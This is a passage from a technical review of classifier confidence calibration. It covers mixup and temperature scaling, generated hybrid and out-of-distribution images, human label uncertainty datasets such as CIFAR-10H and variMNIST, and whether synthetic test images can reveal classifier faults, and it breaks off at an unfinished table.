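The filter was less reliable on slides that fitted neither class. The researchers ran it on 4,015 slides of tumours that came from other organs and were neither adenocarcinomas nor squamous cell carcinomas. It marked 78.5% of them as low-confidence, compared with more than 99% of the artificial slides between the two cancers. The other 862 slides got a confident but wrong diagnosis of one of the two cancers.

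## Training on hybrids to lower unwarranted confidence

Training a classifier on blended images usually lowers its confidence on ordinary ones, and often brings that confidence closer to its accuracy. But rescaling the outputs of an ordinary classifier after training often works as well or better, and takes almost no effort. Training on hybrids would be worth the extra effort if it made a classifier less confident about naturally ambiguous images in particular, but there is very little evidence on whether it does.

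### Why a shared label lowers confidence

A classifier learns by reducing a loss, which measures how badly its output fits the label. The usual loss is cross-entropy,

L = −Σᵢ qᵢ ln pᵢ,

where qᵢ is the share of the label that belongs to class i and pᵢ is the classifier's probability for that class. An ordinary label gives the whole share to one class. A hybrid can have a shared label, such as 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog.

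| Output (cat, dog) | Loss if the label is cat | Loss if the label is 0.7 cat, 0.3 dog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.70, 0.30 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.765 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.010 | 1.389 |

With the ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as confidence in that label rises. This continues even after the classifier gets every training picture right, because softmax never outputs exactly 1.

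With the shared label, the loss is smallest when the outputs are 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, where it is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611. At 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.7 × 0.010 + 0.3 × 4.605 = 1.389, nearly all of it from the dog term. The slope of the loss with respect to the cat's raw score is p − q, the output minus the label. Training therefore raises the score when the cat output is below 0.7 and lowers it when the output is above 0.7.

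Ordinary labels could have the same effect if the data contained ten copies of the picture, seven labelled "cat" and three labelled "dog". Real collections rarely contain such copies, and a large network can memorise the label of a single ambiguous picture. A shared label records the whole split on one picture, which is also the idea behind training on fused class impressions. This only helps if the split is right, because labelling a picture 0.7 "cat" when everyone sees a plain cat teaches the classifier to be underconfident.

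### What mixup does to calibration

Mixup, the most studied method of this kind, overlays random pairs of training pictures and combines their labels using the same weights. It draws new weights at random for each pair, from a distribution set by a parameter called α. When α is small, one picture nearly always gets almost all the weight, and when α is 1, every weighting is equally likely.

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) found in *On Mixup Training* that mixup improved calibration on a range of image collections and networks. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The light setting of α was 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100.

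| | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: calibration error | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 95.1% | 2.3% | 78.3% | 4.9% |
| Light mixup | 96.2% | 1.9% | 79.6% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0% | 10.0% | 79.5% | 9.1% |

The larger errors at α = 1 come from underconfidence. If all of the 10% error is underconfidence, the network's mean confidence on CIFAR-10 was about 86%, although it was right 96% of the time. This is expected because at α = 1 the heavier picture has an average weight of only 0.75, so most of the labels assign well under 100% to either class.

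Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether the calibration benefit came from the overlaid pictures or from their mixed labels. They overlaid pictures as before but gave each overlay only the label of the more heavily weighted picture. The benefit disappeared. They conclude that one-class labels are probably one cause of modern networks' overconfidence.

Mixup also lowered confidence on images unlike the training data. The AUC-ROC for detecting such images from the classifier's low confidence rose from 0.81 to 0.83 for photographs of new classes, and from 0.73 to 0.96 for random noise. The gain was larger for noise, which is very different from an ambiguous photograph.

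### Rescaling the outputs afterwards

Temperature scaling is a much simpler remedy for overconfidence. It divides all of a trained classifier's raw scores by one number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence without changing any predicted class. The tester picks the temperature that gives the best calibration on images held back from training.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, compared mixup with ordinary training before and after rescaling. They made 48 comparisons, using four image collections, four sizes of ResNet and three values of α. Mixup had the lower calibration error in 29 of them before rescaling, but the higher error in 39 afterward. The results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 follow this pattern.

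| | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 3.99% | 0.79% |
| Mixup, α = 0.1 | 2.22% | 1.07% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 11.5% | 0.91% |

The harm is small here, at most about 0.3 percentage points, and rescaling matters far more than the choice of training method. There are also exceptions, such as mixup with α = 0.1 on CIFAR-100, which stayed better than ordinary training for all four networks.

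Wang and colleagues blame the shared labels. On average, mixup moves every label towards an even split among all the classes, which penalises confidence on every picture. Mixing only the labels raised the error after rescaling to 1.64% in the same example. Mixing only the pictures and keeping one-class labels lowered it to 0.46%, though accuracy was lower than with full mixup. Nearly the same pictures-only variant had lost its benefit in the earlier study. The two results are compatible because shared labels lower confidence, which rescaling can also do afterwards.

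A hypothetical two-class example shows how shared labels could do harm. Suppose an ordinary network has a confidence of 0.999 on easy pictures, which it always gets right, and 0.95 on hard ones, which it gets right 80% of the time. Rescaling with a temperature of about 2.1 changes these confidences to 0.96 and 0.80, close to the actual accuracies of 100% and 80%. If training with shared labels has pushed both confidences to 0.85, no temperature can separate them.

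As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose mixing each pair of pictures twice with different weights, working out what the network would have output for each picture alone, and training on the original one-class labels. Their best version had higher average accuracy than ordinary training on all four collections and slightly lower calibration error after rescaling. But it drops the label shared between the two classes, so it no longer teaches the classifier what to output for a hybrid.

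### The dispute since then

*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) confirms that mixup can be worse than ordinary training after rescaling. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) reported that averaging several networks trained with mixup makes them underconfident, because averaging and mixup both lower confidence.

By contrast, *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* proves that mixup improves calibration in certain high-dimensional statistical models. In experiments with deliberately wrong labels, *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) found that rescaling an ordinary network could not close the gap to mixup. This matters for hybrids because a single temperature for all images can't lower confidence on a half-closed 8 while leaving it high on a clear one, unless the raw scores already differ. However,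 a clear picture with a wrong label is not the same as an ambiguous picture.

Recent papers still disagree about how mixup affects calibration. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes it as consistently associated with better calibration, while *SAMix* (2025) says it can make calibration worse when straight-line blends don't fit the structure of the data. For networks that provide some of their own training labels, *CalibrateMix* (2025) advises against mixing two difficult pictures or two that the network labelled itself, since those labels may be wrong.

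### More realistic blends

Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, attribute mixup's weak results to its unrealistic pictures. They instead use a diffusion model to generate mixtures of two classes, such as 60% cat and 40% dog. Because every mixture in a series starts from the same random noise, the layout stays similar while one animal gradually turns into the other.

The requested mixture is a poor label, because the animal may change abruptly somewhere along the series. Luo and colleagues therefore relabel each picture with CLIP. They measure where the picture's features lie on the line between the average features of the two classes, from 0 to 1, and convert this position v into a label:

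λ = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(v − 0.5))).

They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with different combinations of pictures, labels and losses. The squared-error loss in the table is the squared difference between output and label.

| | Calibration error | After rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 13.59% | 2.93% |
| Mixup, cross-entropy | 8.68% | 2.14% |
| Generated hybrids, cross-entropy | 2.47% | 2.47% |
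| Mixup, squared error | 2.49% | 2.49% |
| Generated hybrids, squared error | 1.29% | 1.29% |
| Generated hybrids with the requested mixture as label, squared error | 5.20% | 3.33% |
| Generated pictures of single classes, squared error | 10.84% | 2.48% |

The full method has the lowest error, but the table doesn't show that realism is the reason. With cross-entropy, the generated hybrids were much better than mixup before rescaling and slightly worse after it. They were clearly better after rescaling only when the loss was squared error. Luo and colleagues argue that squared error suits pairs of hybrids that look alike but have different labels, because it fits both labels equally well, whereas cross-entropy favours the more certain one.

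The labels may also partly serve the same purpose as temperature scaling. Luo and colleagues chose s on validation images, and a larger s makes the trained classifier more confident. With s = 2.3, their value for CIFAR-100, a picture with exactly the average features of a cat gets a label of only 0.76 for "cat". That label describes a typical cat poorly, but it is useful for tuning confidence. This overlap with temperature scaling would explain why rescaling afterwards changes nothing.

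Training on hybrids did help with out-of-distribution images. It gave a detection score (AUC-ROC) of 0.92 for a CIFAR-10 classifier shown unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary network with rescaling and 0.82 for mixup. Mixup did worse than ordinary training here, unlike in the tests by Thulasidasan and colleagues.

### Training on images that fit no class

A training image can have a uniform label, which gives every class the same share, instead of a label split between two classes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, add images with uniform labels, often called negatives, to ordinary training. The loss is the usual cross-entropy for real images plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform split and the classifier's output for negatives.

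Nobody can collect every kind of unfamiliar image, so Lee and colleagues look for negatives close to the real data. In their example with points on a plane, a hundred negatives scattered over a square 100 units wide left the classifier overconfident near the real data. The same number in a square 40 units wide, about six times as dense, produced low confidence everywhere outside the data. According to *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018), the intuition is that low confidence at the edge of the data will spread to everything beyond it.

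In an experiment with real photographs as negatives, training a classifier to be less confident on the negatives didn't always lower its confidence on other unfamiliar images. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that fall below a confidence threshold that 95% of familiar images pass.

| Classifier's task | Negatives in training | Unfamiliar test images | Ordinary training | With negatives |
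| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 99.9% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 49.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | House numbers | 13.7% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Tiny-ImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | LSUN (scenes) | 14.0% | 10.5% |

The CIFAR-10 classifier learned to recognise house numbers as unfamiliar, but it got slightly worse at detecting other unfamiliar photographs.

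Lee and colleagues therefore train a GAN to make the negatives. Its generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real and that get a nearly uniform output from the classifier. GASTeN's loss has the same structure, but its classifier stays fixed. Lee and colleagues alternate between training the classifier and the generator, so each new batch of images also trains the classifier to be less confident.

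With these negatives, the share of LSUN scenes that the CIFAR-10 classifier caught rose from 14.0% to 39.1%. This was far better than with house numbers, but it still missed most of the scenes. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports a likely weakness. In simple test cases, the generated points covered only part of the edge of the data, even after much tuning.

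du Mas des Bourboux (2022), in *TrustGAN*, turns the generator's aim around. His generator looks for images that make the classifier highly confident, and the classifier then learns to give those images a uniform output. Two further terms in the generator's loss reward variety, one in the images and one in the predicted classes. In about 10% of cases, the classifier trains on images from an earlier version of the generator, so that it doesn't forget old attacks.

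He tested the method on a classifier of handwritten digits, using a confidence scale on which 0 means a uniform output and 1 means certainty. Mean confidence fell from 0.84 to 0.03 on pictures of clothes and from 0.71 to 0.03 on CIFAR-10 photographs, while accuracy on real digits stayed at 99%. Neither collection was in the training data, so in this case low confidence carried over to new kinds of image.

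TrustGAN has no discriminator, so nothing in it keeps the generated images realistic. Nothing keeps the generator from making clean digits either, and a clean 8 would be an easy way to get high confidence. Training the classifier to give that 8 low confidence would be a mistake. Du Mas des Bourboux recommends a generator much smaller than the classifier, so that the generator's attacks don't stop the classifier from learning its task.

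### When a uniform label is right

The right label depends on what the image shows. The table compares two outputs of a ten-digit classifier by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from each label, where 0 is a perfect fit.

| Output | From a uniform label | From a label of half 8, half 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 for every digit | 0 | 1.61 |
| 0.48 each for 8 and 9, 0.005 for each other digit | 2.08 | 0.04 |

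The uniform label is the better one for a picture of a shoe, because no digit is correct and an even spread is the closest softmax can come to "none of these". It is wrong for a hybrid of an 8 and a 9, because it gives 3 the same probability as 8. A classifier that learned this would lose the information that the digit is either 8 or 9, which someone could use, for example, to check a postcode against the two possible addresses.

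Neither label suits an unfamiliar image with a definite class, such as the ultrasound scan with an implant, because a uniform label would teach the classifier to ignore evidence of that class.

In a two-class task, an image that fits both classes and an image that fits neither get the same label, 0.5 for each class, so training can't teach the classifier to tell them apart. With more classes, images at the edge of the data can include both kinds. Training with a generator like the one by Lee and colleagues gives them all the uniform label, even those between two classes.

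### What people see in overlays

Mixup takes its labels from the blending weights. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) tested whether these labels match what people see. They made 2,070 overlays of CIFAR-10 pictures with weights between 0.1 and 0.9. They told 81 people which two classes each overlay contained and asked them to estimate the weights and say how sure they were.

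The median estimate for even blends was close to 0.5. Across the full range of blends, the estimates followed a rough S-curve, changing fastest around the middle. Estimates for individual pictures could be far off, averaging 0.99 for the bird in one even blend of a bird and a cat, and 0.87 for the car in an even blend of a car and a bird. People's average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.79 for the most uneven blends and 0.63 for the even ones.

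In a separate test, 70 people looked at a series of overlays and picked the one that looked most like an even mixture. The average choice was again near 0.5. But for 101 of 249 pairs of pictures, at least one version of the test gave a midpoint that was off by 0.15 or more.

These estimates aren't quite class probabilities, because someone who clearly sees both animals in an overlay will also answer 0.5. Telling people the two classes also keeps them from naming a third. In an extra study, eight people could spread their answer over all ten classes and sometimes gave probability to classes that weren't in the blend.

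Collins and colleagues then trained two kinds of network on 7,000 ordinary pictures plus the 2,070 overlays with different labels. They tested the networks on 3,000 pictures from CIFAR-10H, a collection in which about 51 people labelled each CIFAR-10 test picture. The cross-entropy in the table measures how badly the networks' outputs matched the spread of people's answers.

| Labels of the overlays | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
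| --- | --- | --- |
| No overlays | 2.02 | 0.28 |
| Random | 2.11 | 0.24 |
| Uniform | 2.16 | 0.25 |
| Blending weights (mixup) | 1.65 | 0.23 |
| People's estimates | 1.78 | 0.24 |
| People's estimates, softened by their uncertainty | 1.48 | 0.19 |

People's estimates alone worked slightly worse than the blending weights, although the difference is within the margin of error. Adding people's uncertainty gave the best results, but it also made the labels softer (less certain) than the others. Softening the mixup labels by the same average amount would show how much of the gain comes from human judgment. All these networks performed poorly, since one that always gave each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 would have a cross-entropy of 2.30.

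The advantage didn't appear in a larger test. Collins and colleagues fitted a curve to people's estimates for each pair of classes and used the curves to label a constant supply of new overlays. Cross-entropy was 1.16 with these labels and 1.15 with ordinary mixup, and calibration error was 0.10 with both. The curves left out people's uncertainty, which had produced the advantage in the smaller test.

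### Whether lower confidence carries over to real ambiguity

Unrealistic training images can improve calibration. Training on overlays with random labels reduced the calibration error in the smaller test from 0.28 to 0.24, almost as much as mixup did, but did not improve the match with people's answers. Meaningless labels can therefore reduce a network's overconfidence, so a lower calibration error on ordinary images is not evidence that a classifier has learned anything about ambiguity.

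Teaching a classifier about ambiguity probably takes more realistic training images. A classifier can fit a training set of overlays by splitting the probability when a picture looks like a double exposure and being confident otherwise. It would then be highly confident about a real animal that could be a cat or a dog, because the picture has no such transparency. The CIFAR-10 classifier that learned to detect only house numbers shows that such shortcuts happen. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) cites experiments in which altered images that stayed close to the real data improved calibration more than mixup did, but the experiments didn't measure the response to ambiguity.

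The CIFAR-10H test comes closest to measuring that response, because it compares the network's outputs with people's disagreement about real photographs. Mixup reduced the cross-entropy from 2.02 to 1.65, which is encouraging. But the average covers all 3,000 pictures, and people probably agree about most of them. A network could improve this score by becoming less confident about every picture, because it would make fewer confident errors. Rescaling the ordinary network's outputs might achieve much of the same gain.

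A more direct test would rescale every network first, then compare their outputs separately on the photographs that people disagree about and on those they don't. Training on hybrids would have worked as intended if confidence fell on the first group and stayed high on the second. The test could also use the ambiguous video stills that Sanders and colleagues collected, together with people's judgments of them.

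## Whether a hybrid image can reveal a fault in a classifier

A hybrid image can reveal a fault in a classifier only if the tester knows, from a source other than the classifier, what confidence is right for that image. For digits and everyday objects, the best guide is the share of people who give each answer. Most sets of hybrids include too few human answers for this, so their results are often better evidence that classifiers differ than that a particular one is wrong.

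### What high and low confidence would show

An image on a classifier's decision boundary isn't necessarily ambiguous because, as Weiss and colleagues argue, the boundary is a property of the classifier and ambiguity is a property of the image. The image may also be clear, invalid or out-of-distribution, and the right confidence is different in each case.

| Image | High confidence would show | Low confidence would show |
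| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous, with people's answers close to an even split | Overconfidence | A correct response, if the probability goes to the right classes |
| Clear and ordinary | A correct response if the class is right, otherwise a serious error | Underconfidence, and probably a boundary in the wrong place |
| Out-of-distribution, with a definite class | Successful generalisation if the class is right, otherwise a serious error | Reasonable caution, which more training data could remove |
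| Invalid | A fault, if such images can reach the classifier in use | The closest that softmax can come to refusing the image |

If a generator has steered an image toward a classifier's decision boundary, the classifier's confidence is low because the generator made it low. The image can therefore show that the classifier is unsure about something clear, but not that it is overconfident. A test of overconfidence needs images made or chosen without using that classifier's confidence.

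*An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (Yousefzadeh, 2023) defines an image's ambiguity relative to a given network. The measure uses the image's distance, in the network's internal feature space, from the decision boundaries and from the convex hull of each class's training images (the smallest region without dents or gaps that contains them all). An image is ambiguous for that network if it lies close to a boundary and far from its predicted class's hull.

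This is a sensible way to decide when a classifier should decline to answer, because a single score can flag ordinary mistakes, adversarially altered images and out-of-distribution images. But retraining the network would change an image's score, so the score can't be an independent standard for the network's confidence. Yousefzadeh's analysis also identifies regions that are unknown to a network but where its confidence is guaranteed to be high. A search for boundary images would never find these regions.

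### How much natural ambiguity there is

Real ambiguous images would avoid many of these problems, but standard collections contain few of them. Weiss and colleagues describe only a few of their 18 MNIST digits as clearly ambiguous. They looked only at the images with the highest entropy, so they may have missed ambiguous digits about which their network was confident, which are the ones a test of overconfidence needs.

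Asking people about every image avoids this problem. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues did this in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) to build CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They showed each of 2,571 participants 200 images, 20 from each class, and asked them to click on one of ten labels as quickly and accurately as possible. After they removed 14 people who failed the attention checks, 511,400 answers remained.

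People mostly agreed. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) calculated a label uncertainty score from these answers and found that it was below 0.1 for more than 80% of the images. The images that people found hard are among the remaining ones, which number at most 2,000. The paper also found that more accurate classifiers tend to make their errors on images with higher label uncertainty, so ambiguity accounts for a larger share of the remaining errors as classifiers improve.

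CIFAR-10 probably overstates how often people disagree about photographs in general, because its images are so small. Peterson and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, since people make few errors on sharp photographs of clearly different objects.

Sanders and colleagues looked for ambiguity in videos instead. They argue that photographers and editors pick pictures that show their subject clearly, whereas a random video frame often doesn't. Their collection, SQUID-E, has 12,000 frames from 2,000 videos of 20 kinds of event, such as weddings and protests. For 1,800 frames, they asked six people how likely the frame was to have come from a video of a particular event. The average answer was 95% or higher for only 16% to 19% of the frames, depending on which other frames appeared on the screen.

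Sanders and colleagues know which event the video behind each frame shows, so a tester can check whether a classifier is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, even on frames where people are unsure. The classifier might use real evidence that people overlook, and its high confidence would then be justified. A tester can't do this check on a generated digit between 8 and 9, because no writer meant it as one or the other.

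The cause of the uncertainty also differs. In CIFAR-10H and SQUID-E, people are often unsure because something is missing from the picture, such as fine detail or the bride at a wedding. A typical hybrid is ambiguous because it has features of two classes. Suppose a classifier of 8s, 9s and 3s gives raw scores of 8, 8 and 0 to a digit with strong signs of both 8 and 9, and scores of 1, 1 and 0 to a faint smudge. Softmax turns the first set of scores into 0.50, 0.50 and almost 0, and the second into 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The classifier has low confidence in both cases, but a tester who had tried only one kind of image couldn't be sure how the classifier would respond to the other.

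### When the choice of images decides the result

Weiss and colleagues object to how AmbiguousMNIST's images were chosen. Its makers generated a large number of digits with a VAE, then filtered and sorted them using two techniques for predicting classifier errors. Weiss and colleagues point out that using the chosen images to compare such techniques would be circular, because the images may be unusually easy to detect for techniques similar to those two and unusually hard for others.

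This effect can be large. Suppose two uncertainty measures, A and B, each flag 60% of all ambiguous images, independently of each other. If a test set contains only ambiguous images that A has flagged, A detects 100% of them and B detects 60%, so A appears far better even though the two measures are equally good.

The same thing happens when researchers compare classifiers. If they generate images at one classifier's boundary and test a second classifier on them, the second will usually be more confident, even if it is better calibrated. If they generate the images at the second classifier's boundary instead, the first may be more confident.

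Selecting images by one network's uncertainty doesn't guarantee that other networks will be uncertain about them. Weiss and colleagues repeated their mixed training with AmbiguousMNIST, whose ambiguous images had been selected for high entropy. Average entropy on its ambiguous test images was 0.88, compared with 1.22 for their own images, which had not been selected that way.

There are several remedies, each with a cost:

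- AmbiGuess doesn't use any classifier's uncertainty, but its labels come from its own discriminators, which can also be wrong.
- AmbiGAN's 50 classifiers make its images less dependent on the quirks of any one of them. But the tester has to train all 50, and the images may still favour classifiers that resemble them.
- People can choose the images. This is cheap for easy tasks. Peterson and colleagues paid $1.50 per participant, so their half a million answers cost less than $4,000 before any fees. It would be much more expensive for lung scans, which only specialists can judge.

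Another option is to use the classifiers under test to make the images, but to treat them all alike.

### Images on which two classifiers confidently disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, generated images that two classifiers confidently assign to different classes. At least one classifier must be wrong, and people's answers show which. These images avoid the main weakness of boundary images because both classifiers are confident, and the test doesn't favour either classifier in advance.

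To score an image for classifiers A and B and the digits 7 and 3, Golan and colleagues calculate

c = min{A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7)},

where A(7) is the probability that A gives to a 7 being present. If A outputs 0.95 for 7 and 0.02 for 3, and B outputs 0.80 for 3 and 0.10 for 7, the score is the smallest of 0.95, 0.98, 0.80 and 0.90, which is 0.80. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the score. An image counts as controversial at 0.75 or above.

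Golan and colleagues replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, so a classifier could detect two digits in an image, or none. They also adjusted each classifier's confidence on ordinary test images so that general overconfidence would not distort the comparison.

Golan and colleagues compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits, which makes 36 pairs. Thirty people saw 20 controversial images for each pair, 720 in total, along with 100 ordinary MNIST images. They rated how likely each digit was to be present on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and the ratings didn't have to add up to 100%. The researchers then calculated how well each classifier's outputs correlated with each person's ratings.

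Most of the classifiers were discriminative, meaning they learn only to tell the classes apart. When two of these disagreed, the image was often meaningless to people, so both were wrong. One of them had trained on many pictures that weren't digits, but it still detected digits in meaningless images. A generative classifier called ABS matched people best. It uses a separate VAE for each digit to estimate how well the image fits that digit. No classifier predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

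For hybrids, the most interesting controversial images are those people find ambiguous. If one classifier confidently detects only a 7, another confidently detects only a 3, and people are evenly divided, then both classifiers are overconfident. Golan and colleagues note that some of their images were ambiguous to people, but they didn't set out to produce such images or analyse them separately.

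Correlation with people's responses also doesn't directly test confidence. It stays the same if all of a classifier's outputs move halfway toward 0.5, so that 0.9 becomes 0.7 and 0.1 becomes 0.3. A classifier could therefore correlate well with people and still be too confident or not confident enough.

The number of images also grows quickly with the number of classes and classifiers. Ten classes and nine classifiers already allow 3,240 combinations, and Golan and colleagues suggest testing only a sample for larger tasks.

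### Asking people about boundary images

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, collected human answers for far more images. They used a diffusion model to generate handwritten digits near the boundaries of five classifiers. For some images, a single classifier had to assign a probability above 0.4 to each of two digits. For others, two classifiers had to choose different digits, each with more than 0.9 confidence. Earlier methods without a diffusion model often produced images that people could not recognise, so their answers were nearly random.

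The researchers checked validity separately. They showed about 20,000 generated images to 400 people, who answered only whether each image was a digit, and kept the answers of the 276 who passed an attention check. They trained a network to predict the share of people who would say yes. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with people's answers. They used this network to guide the generator and to remove images with a score of 0.5 or below. This limit is fairly lenient, since an image could pass even if almost half of people would say it isn't a digit.

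In the main experiment, people named the digit in each image. After excluding 154 of 400 participants, Wei and colleagues had 116,715 answers for 19,943 images, which they released as variMNIST. For about half of the images, nearly everyone gave the same answer (the entropy of the answers was close to zero). This is probably the best evidence that many images are clear to people even when classifiers have low confidence or confidently disagree about them.

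Wei and colleagues count an image as a success if at least 80% of the answers name one of the two intended digits and each of these digits gets at least 10%. If the first condition holds but one digit gets less than 10%, they call the result biased. Together, successes and biased results made up nearly 80% of the images. The success rate was above 35% for the pairs 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8.

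An image counted as a success may not be ambiguous, because each image got only about six answers, and one different answer out of six is 17%. If 3% of people would name the second digit by mistake, a clear image still has a 17% chance of getting at least one such answer from six people. It is also common for an ambiguous image to be counted as clear. If 80% of people read an image as a 4 and 20% as a 9, all six will agree about a quarter of the time.

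The images on which two classifiers disagreed allow a fairer comparison between them. The table shows approximately how often people chose the same digit as each classifier.

| | Accuracy on MNIST | People chose the same digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORnet-Z | 98.9% | almost 60% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 98.3% | 30% |
| Small VGG | 98.2% | almost 60% |
| Vision transformer | 97.2% | 30% |
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 20% |

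The perceptron and the small VGG were almost equally accurate on ordinary digits, but people agreed with the VGG about twice as often as with the perceptron. The absolute agreement rates are less informative because the two classifiers always chose different digits, so even two excellent classifiers could not both match people's answers more than half the time.

Before the small VGG was trained on human answers, the rank correlation between its entropy and that of people was only 0.08. After training on a mixture of MNIST and variMNIST, the correlation rose to 0.74 on images held back from training. The value of 0.08 may be misleadingly low, because Wei and colleagues had selected many of the images for extreme confidence values. But the later correlation of 0.74 shows that a small network can learn which digits people disagree about.

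*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability on Facial Expressions* (2025) describes the same approach for generated faces, such as ones between fear and surprise. The entropy of people's answers was mostly between 0.5 and 2.0, so complete agreement seems to have been rarer than with digits. But people may also disagree about the expressions in ordinary photographs, so this doesn't necessarily mean the method works better on faces.

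### Whether results carry over to real images

A tester who picks the classifier with the best confidence on hybrids wants it to do best on real ambiguous images too. The comparison of ConvNeXt and ViT by Teixeira and colleagues can't show whether it would, because all its ambiguous images were computer-made.

The experiments by Golan and colleagues give some reason for caution. ABS matched people best across all the images, but the discriminative classifiers matched them better on the ordinary MNIST images alone. A second experiment, with 60 people and seven classifiers of CIFAR-10 images, had a similar result. A hybrid of the generative and discriminative approaches matched people best overall, but a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet matched them best on ordinary photographs.

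This evidence is indirect because it concerns how closely classifiers match people, not whether their confidence is right, and the comparison was with ordinary images rather than ambiguous ones. It does show that a ranking on synthetic images may not hold on real ones.

There is better evidence that the fault also occurs with real photographs. Peterson and colleagues report that ordinary classifiers don't show human-like uncertainty on CIFAR-10 photographs. Even when a network's first choice matched people's, its confidence could be too high or too low. They then trained eight kinds of network on CIFAR-10H, using either the usual single labels or the full spread of people's answers. The networks trained on the full spread were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Their average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images was also higher, at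 84.5% compared with 83.5%.

CIFAR-10H would also allow a direct test of whether classifier rankings carry over from hybrids to real photographs. A researcher could rank a dozen classifiers by how closely they match people's answers on CIFAR-10 hybrids, rank them again on the real photographs that people disagree about, and compare the two rankings. The researcher would need to collect human answers for the hybrids in the same way as CIFAR-10H did for the photographs.

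### Whether the images have to be realistic

Software testers usually don't count a program's response to an invalid input as a fault, because the specification gives no correct output for it. By this reasoning, when a digit classifier confidently labels a meaningless smudge "8", the label isn't a fault, because no other digit would be more correct. Maryam and colleagues similarly warn users of their test tool that a misclassified image may be invalid.

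The argument is convincing for accuracy but weaker for confidence. No digit is the right label for a smudge, but high confidence in any digit is still wrong. Whether this matters depends on where the classifier is used. A program that reads scans directly from one machine may never receive a meaningless image, but a public website will receive many.

Vision scientists have had a similar debate about experiments on the brain. *In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) defends the use of simple artificial pictures, such as bars and gratings, to study cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Many features occur together in a photograph, so if a cell responds to a picture of a forest, it is hard to tell whether it is responding to the vertical edges, the contrast or something that tends to accompany them. With a grating, an experimenter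 can change one property and leave the rest alone.

They list five improvements researchers had made to the standard model of these cells, such as adding mechanisms that adjust to brightness and contrast. All five came from experiments with artificial pictures. They would still use natural images, but to test finished models rather than to build them.

Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argue that natural images are also vital for research, because the goal is to understand how the brain processes what animals see. The two sides agreed on the final test. Dan and Rust both co-authored *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), which says we can claim to know what the visual system does once we can predict its responses to arbitrary images, including natural ones.

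The debate continued at a 2016 symposium of the Vision Sciences Society (VSS), *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*. Johannes Burge said that many models explain responses to artificial images very well but generalise poorly to natural ones. David Brainard proposed physically accurate computer graphics as a compromise. These look fairly natural but let the experimenter control each object and light source.

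How realistic a hybrid has to be depends on the claim a tester wants to make. Some claims are about a mechanism inside the classifier, for example that its confidence in "8" depends mainly on whether the lower loop is closed. A tester could check this by drawing a series of digits in which only the gap in the loop changes, shrinking in ten equal steps. The digits needn't look like anyone's handwriting.

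Artificial images can even be better than natural ones for revealing a fault. Golan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image. This works because owners photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. The classifier would do well on new photographs of the same kind, so only unusual images would expose the shortcut.

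This defence covers only unrealistic images that are controlled, though. A grating has a few known properties, but a GAN's hybrid lacks the realism of a photograph and may differ from real digits in texture, stroke width and many other ways that nobody chose. If confidence falls on such an image, the tester can't tell which difference caused the fall.

The other kind of claim is about reliability in use, for example that a classifier is right 95% of the time when its confidence is 0.95. Testing this requires images like those the classifier will receive, in about the same proportions. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.98 on every evenly ambiguous image but is right only about half the time on them. The table shows how much this fault would matter at two proportions of ambiguous images.

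| Share of ambiguous images | Resulting errors per 10,000 images | Contribution to the average gap between confidence and accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
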